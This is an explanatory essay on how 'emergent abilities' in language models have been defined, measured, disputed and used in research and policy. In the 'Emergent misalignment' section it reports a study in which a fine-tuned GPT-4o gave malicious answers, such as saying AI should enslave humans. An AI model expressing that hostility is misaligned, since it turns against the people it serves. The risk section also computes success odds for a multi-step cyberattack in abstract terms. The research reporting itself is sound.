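Scores on three-digit sums barely changed as the models grew more than 50-fold, to 6.7 billion parameters, then rose from under 1% to about 80% over a further 26-fold increase. The largest model had probably not memorized the answers, because only 17 of the 2,000 three-digit problems turned up in a search of the training text. It also made mistakes that people make when working out a sum, such as not carrying a 1.

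It is harder to say how sudden the change was, because there was no model between 13 and 175 billion parameters. Not every ability followed this pattern. Scores on word puzzles, such as removing stray characters from between the letters of a word, generally rose smoothly. These models are long obsolete, but their scores are still useful evidence about how abilities change with size.

### Eight tasks and five families of models

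Wei and colleagues grouped GPT-3's arithmetic with seven other tasks on which scores had stayed near chance and then risen well above it. Their results came from the GPT-3, LaMDA, Gopher, Chinchilla and PaLM model families. Four of the tasks came from BIG-Bench, a crowd-sourced collection of over 200 tests. These were arithmetic, transliterating from the phonetic alphabet, unscrambling words and answering questions in Persian. The others tested truthfulness, understanding of spatial concepts described in text, knowledge of 57 subjects, and the ability to tell whether a word has the same meaning in two sentences.

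Performance jumped at different sizes in different model families. On arithmetic, the jump came at 13 billion parameters in GPT-3 but at 68 billion in LaMDA. On 14 BIG-Bench tasks, a PaLM model with 62 billion parameters beat chance, while a LaMDA model with 137 billion and the largest GPT-3 did not. Wei and colleagues suggested that this was because PaLM had better training data and a better design. A threshold such as 13 billion parameters therefore applies to one family of models, and factors other than scale can also produce the jump.

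GPT-3 did no better than chance on the word-meaning test, and Brown and colleagues suspected that its architecture or training objective was the cause. Scale turned out to be enough, since PaLM kept the same general approach and beat chance at 540 billion parameters.

Each point on these graphs is a single model, so chance may affect the results. Training starts from random parameters, and two runs of the same size could end up with different abilities. If one run in ten acquires an ability at one size, half do at the next size, and nine in ten do at the size after that, the average rises steadily. But a researcher who trains one model of each size will see either the whole ability or none of it at each point. Distinguishing this from a true threshold would require training many large models that differ only in their random starting parameters, which is expensive.

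### How a scoring rule can produce a jump

*Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?* (Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo, 2023) proposed that many of the jumps came from how researchers had scored the answers. If a sum has a five-digit answer and a model gets each digit right with probability p, independently of the others, it gets the whole answer right with probability p⁵.

| Chance of getting each digit right | Chance of getting the whole answer right | Average number of wrong digits |
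|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 0.2% | 3.5 |
| 0.5 | 3% | 2.5 |
| 0.7 | 17% | 1.5 |
| 0.9 | 59% | 0.5 |

From each row to the next, per-digit accuracy rises by the same amount and the number of wrong digits falls by one. But the share of fully correct answers rises by 3 percentage points, then 14, then 42, so on a graph of that share the ability seems to appear suddenly.

The same reasoning connects exact scores to scaling laws. If the loss on each digit is ℓ, the chance of getting that digit right is e^(−ℓ), and the chance of getting all L digits right is e^(−Lℓ). A loss that falls smoothly as the model grows can therefore produce a steep rise in exact answers, and the rise is steeper for longer answers. This calculation assumes that errors on different digits are independent, but one missed carry can make several digits wrong. Schaeffer and colleagues acknowledged this but found that the approximation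 still gave curves of the right general shape.

Small tests exaggerate the effect. A model with p = 0.3 gets about 1 answer in 400 right, so it will most likely score zero on a test of 100 questions and seem to have no ability. On 10,000 questions it would get about 24 right.

Multiple-choice tests also have a sharp threshold. On a question with two options, a model scores 0 if it gives the correct option a probability of 0.49 and scores 1 if the probability is 0.51. The Brier score, here the squared difference between 1 and that probability, falls only from 0.26 to 0.24.

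### Tests of the explanation

Schaeffer and colleagues first tested this with the GPT-3 family on two-digit multiplication and four-digit addition. When they counted only exact answers, ability seemed to jump for answers of four or five digits. They then rescored the same outputs by the number of tokens someone would have to add, delete or replace to correct each answer, and performance improved smoothly with model size. With more test questions, even the small models beat chance on exact answers.

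"Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?" also examined published results from BIG-Bench. Of the benchmark's 39 preferred scoring methods, at most 5 showed possible emergence. Of the emergent abilities in a separate list that Jason Wei labelled by hand, more than 92% appeared under just two methods, exact match and multiple choice. That percentage is hard to interpret without knowing what share of all tests used those two methods, because a widely used method will account for many jumps in performance even if it causes none. Rescoring LaMDA's multiple-choice answers with the Brier score was a more direct test, and the jumps disappeared.

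The count of 5 in 39 also depends on a cutoff. To find candidates, Schaeffer and colleagues used an "emergence score", which is roughly the total change in performance divided by the median change between neighbouring model sizes. According to Berti and colleagues, who call the cutoff "notably stringent", the score had to be above 100. In GPT-3's results, three-digit addition has a total change of 80.25 points and a median step of 0.25, for a score of 321. Two-digit addition has a total change of 98 points and a median step of 3, for a score of only 33, so it would fail the test even though performance rose from 12% to 100% over the last three models.

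Finally, Schaeffer and colleagues deliberately produced jumps in measured ability by changing how they scored networks. They trained small networks to compress photographs and rebuild them, and the average error fell smoothly as the networks grew. When they instead measured the share of photographs rebuilt with an error below a fixed cutoff, the ability seemed to appear suddenly. They got a similar result with handwritten characters by giving credit only when a network classified every character in a group correctly.

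These experiments show convincingly that a scoring rule can make a smooth change look like a jump, but not that every reported jump arose this way. Schaeffer and colleagues explicitly declined to claim that language models cannot have emergent abilities. They could not query several of the models in question, including Gopher, Chinchilla and the first PaLM.

### Why exact answers may still matter

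Wei replied in a blog post, *Common arguments regarding emergent abilities*, accepting that some jumps disappear under a more lenient scoring rule but not that this makes them unimportant. Wei argued that someone who asks for 15 + 23 wants 38. An answer of 37 may be closer than −2.591, but it is still wrong, and any partial credit would be arbitrary.

Wei also pointed to cases that a harsh scoring rule doesn't easily explain. In transliteration from the phonetic alphabet, the loss itself bends sharply. On some other tasks, performance gets worse over several model sizes before it rises sharply. Steady improvement on each digit can't produce that pattern, because p⁵ never falls when p rises. Asking a model to write out its reasoning also makes small models do worse and large ones do much better, which suggests that the larger models are doing something different.

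The disagreement is partly about what "predictable" means. Schaeffer and colleagues showed that a smooth curve fits existing results. Wei wanted a smooth measure that could forecast the exact score of a larger model, and knew of no substantial evidence for one. According to Wei, researchers could predict GPT-4's loss on some tests from models trained with about a thousandth of the computation, but could not predict other behaviours even from models trained with half the computation.

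The GPT-3 paper reported the jump in arithmetic ability in May 2020. Five months later, *Scaling Laws for Autoregressive Generative Modeling* reported that the loss on correct arithmetic answers improved smoothly with model size. Nobody had used this smooth curve to publicly forecast the jump, because it was published afterward.

*Scaling Laws for Autoregressive Generative Modeling* also gives an example of qualitative change without a jump in the loss. The researchers asked models of different sizes who the first and second presidents of the United States were. The smallest model gave little probability to any sensible answer. Larger models gave George Washington the highest probability for both questions, and only the largest got both right. The loss on the right answers improved smoothly throughout, even though distinguishing the second president from the first is a different ability from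 naming a president. This supports the scale sense of emergence, which allows gradual change, but not the abrupt sense.

### Can developers predict abilities before training?

Researchers have since tried to produce the forecasts that Wei asked for, in some cases by tracking a model's loss instead of its size. *Forecasting Downstream Performance of LLMs With Proxy Metrics* (2026) reviews evidence from 2024 that abilities correspond more closely to pretraining loss than to the number of parameters, and that they often appear once the loss falls below a threshold. If so, a developer who knows the threshold and can forecast the loss can also forecast when the ability will appear. However, the obvious way to find the threshold is to look at models that have already crossed it.

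A second approach, called PassUntil, estimates the probability that a model solves a given problem, even when that probability is tiny, and extrapolates from small models to large ones. It gives a weak ability a very small score where a test too short to detect that ability would give zero.

Other researchers predict the loss on one dataset from the loss on another. *Forecasting Downstream Performance of LLMs With Proxy Metrics* describes a version by Brandfonbrener and colleagues (2025) that extrapolates to about 20 times the training computation. The largest GPT-3 used about 13 times as much computation as the second largest, so this method could have covered the gap between those two models in the arithmetic results. Researchers would still have had to convert the predicted loss into a share of exact answers.

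*Predicting Task Performance with Context-aware Scaling Laws* (2025) presents a formula for predicting task scores from training computation and the amount of relevant text in the prompt. The paper fits the formula to versions of two Llama 2 models, with 7 and 13 billion parameters, and reports that it also works well on other models whose training computation spans a thousandfold range.

According to *Prescriptive Scaling Reveals the Evolution of Language Model Capabilities* (2026), accuracy often follows a simple trend when researchers control the training closely, but models trained in different ways frequently depart from it. Fine-tuning can also change a model's scores substantially while its pretraining computation stays the same. *Signal and Noise* (2025) says that small experiments don't always predict how large models will perform, because on some tests only models trained with a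 lot of computation do better than chance. The paper recommends comparing a test's signal with its noise before using the test to make forecasts.

Researchers have not explained away every jump. *Revisiting the Scaling Properties of Downstream Metrics in Large Language Model Training* (2025) generally treats abilities as predictable, but allows that some jumps may be real breaks connected to the loss. *Evidence of Phase Transitions in Small Transformer-Based Language Models* (2025) reports sudden changes in several continuous measures at once, including the vocabulary and word length of a model's output. This is better evidence of a real change than a jump in exact answers. But it comes from small models during training, so, like grokking, it shows little about what happens when a model gets larger.

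### Trends over time in 2026

METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, measures progress by "time horizon", which is how long skilled humans take on tasks that a model completes half the time. In *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (November 2026), Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues reported that abilities relevant to AI research were improving rapidly and becoming harder to measure.

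Estimates of how fast the time horizon doubles seem fairly robust to errors in the figures for how long the tasks take people. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) reanalysed the data to allow for uncertainty in those figures, and the doubling time changed by less than 10% in every variation. The horizons were much less certain, and one plausible systematic error would raise or lower them by a factor of 2.3.

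The post *metr time horizons now 10x year* estimated that METR time horizons grew about threefold a year before 2024 and tenfold a year by early 2026. These rates correspond to doubling times of roughly 7.6 and 3.6 months. The post forecast a return to slower growth in 2026 or 2027.

These trends follow models by date, and newer models differ from older ones in much more than size. They also combine many tasks, so the average could look smooth even if particular abilities jumped. They therefore don't establish whether abilities appear abruptly with scale, but they do show that a forecast made by extending a smooth curve can still be wrong.

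### Consequences for the 2021 meaning and for risk

These measurements neither support nor refute the Stanford report's claim that training induces abilities that nobody designed. Nobody wrote an addition routine into GPT-3, and that would still be true if its scores had risen in a straight line. The measurements are relevant to the abrupt sense, because they have ruled out many published examples of abrupt emergence, though not all. They are partly relevant to the scale sense, because they show that qualitative change can be gradual and that scale is only one of its causes. They provide little evidence about whether developers anticipated an ability, since a smooth curve can be drawn after the results are known.

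*AI’s Ostensible Emergent Abilities Are a Mirage* (2023), a news article from Stanford's institute for human-centred AI (HAI), went well beyond the findings of Schaeffer and colleagues. It told readers not to worry about "accidentally stumbling onto artificial general intelligence" and quoted Schaeffer as expecting that "we should be able to see it coming". But the experiments covered arithmetic, a set of language tests and some small vision networks, and did not involve forecasting any ability that had yet to appear.

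If abilities improve smoothly with model size, there is much less reason to think that dangers will arrive without warning or that tests on small models reveal nothing about large ones. However, developers who test only whole tasks may still be surprised. Suppose a cyberattack takes 20 steps, all of which must succeed. A model that completes each step with probability 0.90 succeeds 12% of the time, one at 0.95 succeeds 36% of the time, and one at 0.99 succeeds 82% of the time. Developers would see the danger approaching if they tracked the success rate on each step. Even then, if they forecast a rate of 0.95 and are off by 0.02 in either direction, the whole attack's chance of success could be between 23% and 54%.

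Exact success is also what matters to the victim, as Wei's reply would suggest. But an attacker who can try repeatedly doesn't need a reliable model. With a 1% chance of success on each independent attempt, 100 attempts give a 63% chance of at least one success. An ability can therefore be dangerous even if it is weak enough to score zero on a short test.

Other arguments about risk hold even if abilities improve smoothly with model size. Applications built on the same model can still share its flaws, and developers can still overlook an ability they never thought to test. Some harms also increase with size without any jump. For example, Wei and colleagues cited a finding that larger GPT-3 models were more likely to repeat common human falsehoods.

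## How researchers and officials have used the word since 2022

Wei and colleagues' definition became the usual one to quote, but the older meanings stayed in use. By 2024, Rogers and Luccioni had found at least four definitions of "emergent properties" in research on language models. They split one of these into two readings, which apply a harder and a weaker test to the training data.

| Definition or reading | Closest of the five senses |
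|---|---|
| The model has the property although nobody explicitly trained it for that | Untargeted |
| – Strict reading: the model had no training data for the property | None |
| – Loose reading: the developers did not know they had trained the model for it | Unanticipated |
| The model learned the property from its pretraining data | Induced |
| Smaller models lack the property and larger ones have it | Scale |
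| The property appears sharply, at a size nobody could foresee | Abrupt |

They took "not explicitly trained for it" from the Stanford report's remark about GPT-3's few-shot learning. They did not list the report's stated definition, that a system's behavior is induced rather than explicitly constructed. The closest definition on their list is "learned from the pretraining data", which they dismissed as describing any successful training.

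Rogers and Luccioni called "learned from the data" the opposite of "not explicitly trained for it", but one ability, such as GPT-2's French, can fit both descriptions. The two definitions conflict only on the strict reading, which excludes abilities with any basis in the data, a much stronger claim than the Stanford authors needed.

The loose reading is close to the unanticipated sense but not the same. Developers may know that the web is full of chess games and still not expect their model to play chess. GPT-3's developers did expect in-context learning, but they had no list of the passages the model would learn it from.

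Rogers and Luccioni also objected to defining emergence by model size. If the training data contains material similar to the test, a larger model should do better simply because it can learn more of that material. This is a fair objection to treating the ability as mysterious, but it matters less for safety, because a developer who tests only the small model will miss the ability whatever its source.

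Wei contrasted GPT-4's predictable results with the unpredictable ones on other tests. One good reply was that GPT-4's developers knew in advance which results they wanted to forecast and had worked to make them predictable, while nobody had done this for the BIG-Bench tasks. Some of the unpredictability may therefore come from a lack of planning, although developers can plan only for abilities they think to measure.

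### What researchers say they mean

Anna Rogers opened *A Sanity Check on Emergent Properties* (Rogers, 2023), a talk in Copenhagen in November 2023, with a live poll on what the audience thought, and held another near the end. Just before the second poll, Rogers asked which of these the training data would have to lack for GPT-3's ability to translate to count as emergent: word lists, translated word lists, parallel texts, or all French. If only parallel texts had to be absent, the ability could count as emergent even in a model trained on other French text, which the requirement that all French be absent would rule out.

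In July 2024, Rogers reported that the most common meaning of "emergence" in polls was a property that the training data does not account for. She added that this meaning makes the most headlines and has the least evidence behind it. Lecture slides by Rogers (2025) describe a survey of 220 researchers and PhD students in natural language processing. For most of them, "emergence" meant roughly the same as "generalization", and most did not believe in it.

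The respondents probably doubted that models go far beyond their training data. They can hardly have doubted that training produces abilities nobody wrote by hand, since machine learning does just that. The survey therefore gives no reason to reject the induced sense.

Rogers recruited at least some of her 220 respondents from the audiences of her own talks, and people who attend a "sanity check" on emergence may be more sceptical of it than their colleagues. Anyone who answered at the end of a talk had also just heard the case against emergence. Researchers at AI companies, or in computer vision, might have answered differently. The margin of error for a random sample of this size, about 7 percentage points, doesn't account for these possible biases.

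Another survey may help explain why the word provokes strong reactions. Rogers and co-authors asked researchers what they meant by "intelligence", and the 303 respondents agreed most on three criteria, which were generalization, adaptability and reasoning. A reader who links emergence with generalization, and generalization with intelligence, may take "this ability is emergent" to mean "this model is intelligent". Few of the respondents would have accepted the second claim, since the number who called current language models intelligent fell between the numbers for amoebas and ants.

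### What they write in papers

Published papers tend to use the word as Wei and colleagues do. Berti and colleagues surveyed around 100 papers on emergent abilities, and according to Krakauer and colleagues, most of those papers equate emergence with abilities that appear discontinuously as data or models grow. This doesn't show how the whole field uses the word, because Wei and colleagues' article made the phrase "emergent abilities" popular, and a survey of papers on that topic will naturally include many that follow it.

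*Emergence* (2025), a review covering fields from physics to sociology, uses Wei and colleagues' definition for language models and counts more than 5,500 citations of their paper. It traces the definition to Anderson and leaves out Steinhardt, from whom Wei and colleagues said they had adapted it. *Let's talk about emergence*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, says that definitions differ in detail but writers often reduce them to a version of Wei and colleagues'. The post spells the word with a capital E to distinguish the machine-learning term from the ordinary verb.

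The polls and the papers may differ because an author who needs a definition can cite a short, well-known one, while a person in an audience says what the word brings to mind. Even Wei did not keep the meanings separate. Wei found emergent abilities notable partly because the trainer does not explicitly specify them, which is the untargeted sense.

The largest count is in de Wynter's *Awes, Laws, and Flaws From Today's LLM Research* (2024). De Wynter collected highly cited works that referred to the GPT-3 paper or OpenAI's GPT-4 technical report, up to June 2024, and kept 2,054 research papers about language models. De Wynter then used GPT-4o to label each paper on criteria that included whether it claimed emergent behaviour.

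Claims of emergent abilities were common, but they became less so between 2023 and 2024 among papers that reported record results. Only about a quarter of the papers that claimed both record results and emergent abilities used statistical tests, but the figure was about the same for all papers with record results, so weak statistics were a problem of the field and not of emergence in particular. Among the 1,059 most cited papers, de Wynter found no significant difference in citations between those that claimed emergence and those that didn't.

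De Wynter checked 100 papers by hand for each label and found GPT-4o right about 92% of the time on average, with wide variation between labels. Errors of this size matter when a claim is uncommon. If 20% of papers claimed emergence and the labels were 92% accurate both for those papers and for the rest, GPT-4o would flag about 25% of all papers, and about a quarter of those flags would be wrong. The count also puts every sense of the word under one label, so it can't show whether the fall came from authors who had read Schaeffer and colleagues and given up the idea of sudden jumps, or from a general change of fashion.

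### "Emergent misalignment"

AI safety researchers still use the older senses of the word. In *Emergent Misalignment* (2025), Betley and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4o on 6,000 examples of an assistant writing code with security holes without mentioning them. The model then gave malicious answers to questions unrelated to code, such as saying that AI should enslave humans. It did so about 20% of the time on a set of selected questions. When the user in the training examples had asked for insecure code for a legitimate reason, such as a computer security class, the malicious answers to unrelated questions did not appear.

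The model's hostility to people is emergent in the untargeted sense, because the training examples taught only insecure code, and in the unanticipated sense, because the result surprised the researchers. The finding doesn't depend on a comparison between small and large models, so Wei and colleagues' definition would not cover it without further experiments. The hostility also came from fine-tuning, whereas the Stanford report had mostly discussed what pretraining produces.

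### Two attempts to repair the term

Krakauer and colleagues would keep the word for cases in which a network both succeeds at a task and forms a new, simpler internal organisation that explains the success. The simpler description has to "screen off" the details, which means that anyone who has it can predict what the system will do without knowing the individual parameters. They list five signs of emergence and expect at least some of them to be present:

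- adding parts produces a new internal organisation;
- the system changes rapidly, as in a phase transition;
- the system uses compressed representations of its data;
- it finds a new set of basic elements in which to encode regularities;
- it can use what it learned on one task to do another.

Krakauer and colleagues treat a jump in a test score as neither sufficient nor necessary for emergence. A program may do nothing useful until its author adds the last control loop, and then work perfectly, but nobody would call that emergence. One of their better candidates is OthelloGPT, a small network trained only on sequences of legal moves in the board game Othello. Researchers found a representation of the board inside it, and the claim did not depend on the network's size. Krakauer and colleagues still hesitated, because another study had described the representation as a large "bag of heuristics",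 and there was only weak evidence that the network relied on it to predict moves.

Krakauer and colleagues also separate "knowledge-out" from "knowledge-in" emergence. In knowledge-out emergence, many simple, similar parts produce complex behaviour, as in a crystal or a fluid. In knowledge-in emergence, systems such as organisms, economies and language models take in a great deal of structure from a complex environment. If extensive training in effect programs a property into a model, they write, "we would hardly describe the behavior as emergent". The Stanford report's definition is nearly the opposite, since it counts behaviour as emergent because training produced it.

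In-context learning passes part of Krakauer and colleagues' test for emergence. In Xie and colleagues' theory, a single probability for each possible concept sums up what the examples in a prompt reveal about the task, which is the kind of compact description Krakauer and colleagues look for. But in Xie and colleagues' experiment, the order of the examples also affected accuracy, and the summary leaves that out. Function vectors, the compact task representations inside some models, are more promising because they are found in the network itself and not only in a theory of it. For now, in-context learning is a good candidate for emergence in this sense, though the evidence is stronger for small networks than for large ones.

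Havlík agrees that a definition by scale is too superficial, and instead considers an ability emergent because it belongs to the whole network and nobody can deduce it from the behaviour of the individual neurons. If people had only ever built large models, they could not apply Wei and colleagues' definition, which requires that smaller models lack the ability, yet the ability would have arisen in the same way. Havlík therefore treats size, sharpness and the absence of explicit training as features that often accompany emergence, not as competing definitions of it.

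By this standard, in-context learning is emergent in a model of any size. Lu and colleagues had argued that supposedly emergent abilities were mostly in-context learning and so were not emergent. Havlík replies that a prompt is part of the system's activity, not an outside aid, and that at the level of neurons nobody can tell an instruction or an example from the rest of the input. Havlík is right that a model does nothing without input, but the claim about neurons goes too far, because some attention heads are particularly important for learning from examples.

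The larger problem is that Havlík's standard, like Bedau's weak emergence, excludes almost nothing. Rogers and Luccioni similarly accepted that the philosophical notion of emergence fits language models, but said it applies equally well to a simple network that judges whether a review is positive.

The proposals also have opposite consequences for the Stanford argument about risk. The report treated emergent behaviour as a cause for concern because it is hard to understand. For Krakauer and colleagues, emergence makes a system easier to predict and control. Under their definition, the most worrying abilities may be those that are not emergent, because they rest on many shortcuts with no simpler description. An ability to write malware would be just as dangerous if it worked that way. Havlík's definition fits the report's worry better, but it applies to nearly everything a network does, so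 a regulator can't use it to identify which abilities to worry about.

### The word in policy

The Center for Security and Emerging Technology, a policy research group at Georgetown University, set out two meanings for policymakers in *Emergent Abilities in Large Language Models: An Explainer* (2024). In the study of complex systems, emergence describes wholes that people cannot explain just by looking at the parts, and all deep learning involves emergence in this sense. In discussions of language models, according to the explainer, the word has come to mean capabilities that appear suddenly and unpredictably as models, data and computation grow.

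The explainer's distinction is useful, but it doesn't separately include the Stanford report's own definition, which is about design. A reader who knew only the explainer's two meanings would probably think the report was about sudden jumps. Parts of the report support that reading, but its main argument about risk would still hold if every ability had improved gradually.

The same confusion affects claims that research has debunked emergent abilities. These claims could be right about many reported cases of abrupt emergence, because Schaeffer and colleagues showed that the scoring method can create a jump. De Wynter goes further, writing that better statistical methods make emergent abilities "evaporate". That is too strong even for the abrupt sense, since some jumps still appear under other measures. Abilities could still be emergent in the induced sense even if every jump disappeared.

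In *What Is Emerging in Artificial Intelligence Systems*, a note from the Max Planck legal research network, Kim warns that imprecise terms can perpetuate misconceptions about AI. Kim asks what might be emergent about a neural network, and in which sense, and suggests that the answer could inform how the law treats such systems. Whether a developer could have foreseen a harm may matter when a court assigns liability. The sense of "emergent" as unanticipated bears directly on that question, while the abruptness of an ability's appearance matters only as evidence of what the developer could have known.

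Some policy proposals have kept the idea of emergence without using the word. In 2023, Anderljung and colleagues proposed special rules for "frontier models", meaning highly capable foundation models that could have sufficiently dangerous capabilities. Rogers and Luccioni pointed out that this definition only adds a vague condition about danger to the existing term "foundation model". Anderljung and colleagues also sided with Wei in the dispute over scoring rules.

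The EU's AI Act, as adopted in 2024, relies on scale without defining emergence. It presumes that a general-purpose model has "high-impact capabilities", and so may pose a systemic risk, if its training took more than 10²⁵ arithmetic operations. This rule depends on models trained with more computation tending to be more capable, whether or not their abilities appear suddenly. GPT-3, in which the Stanford report's main example of emergence appeared, was trained with about 3 × 10²³ operations, roughly a thirtieth of the threshold. The European Commission can also designate a model as posing a systemic risk on other grounds. This matters for cases like the insecure-code experiment, in which a small amount of further training changed a model's behaviour far more than the computation involved would suggest.

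Rogers and Luccioni had a different worry about the word's effect on policy. If people believe language models are robust and have emergent properties, they may decide that nobody can, or needs to, specify when a model is safe to use. Companies might then release models without good evidence that they work in all the intended situations or for all the people affected. The Stanford authors had used emergence to argue for caution, but a developer could use it as an excuse for not knowing what a product will do.
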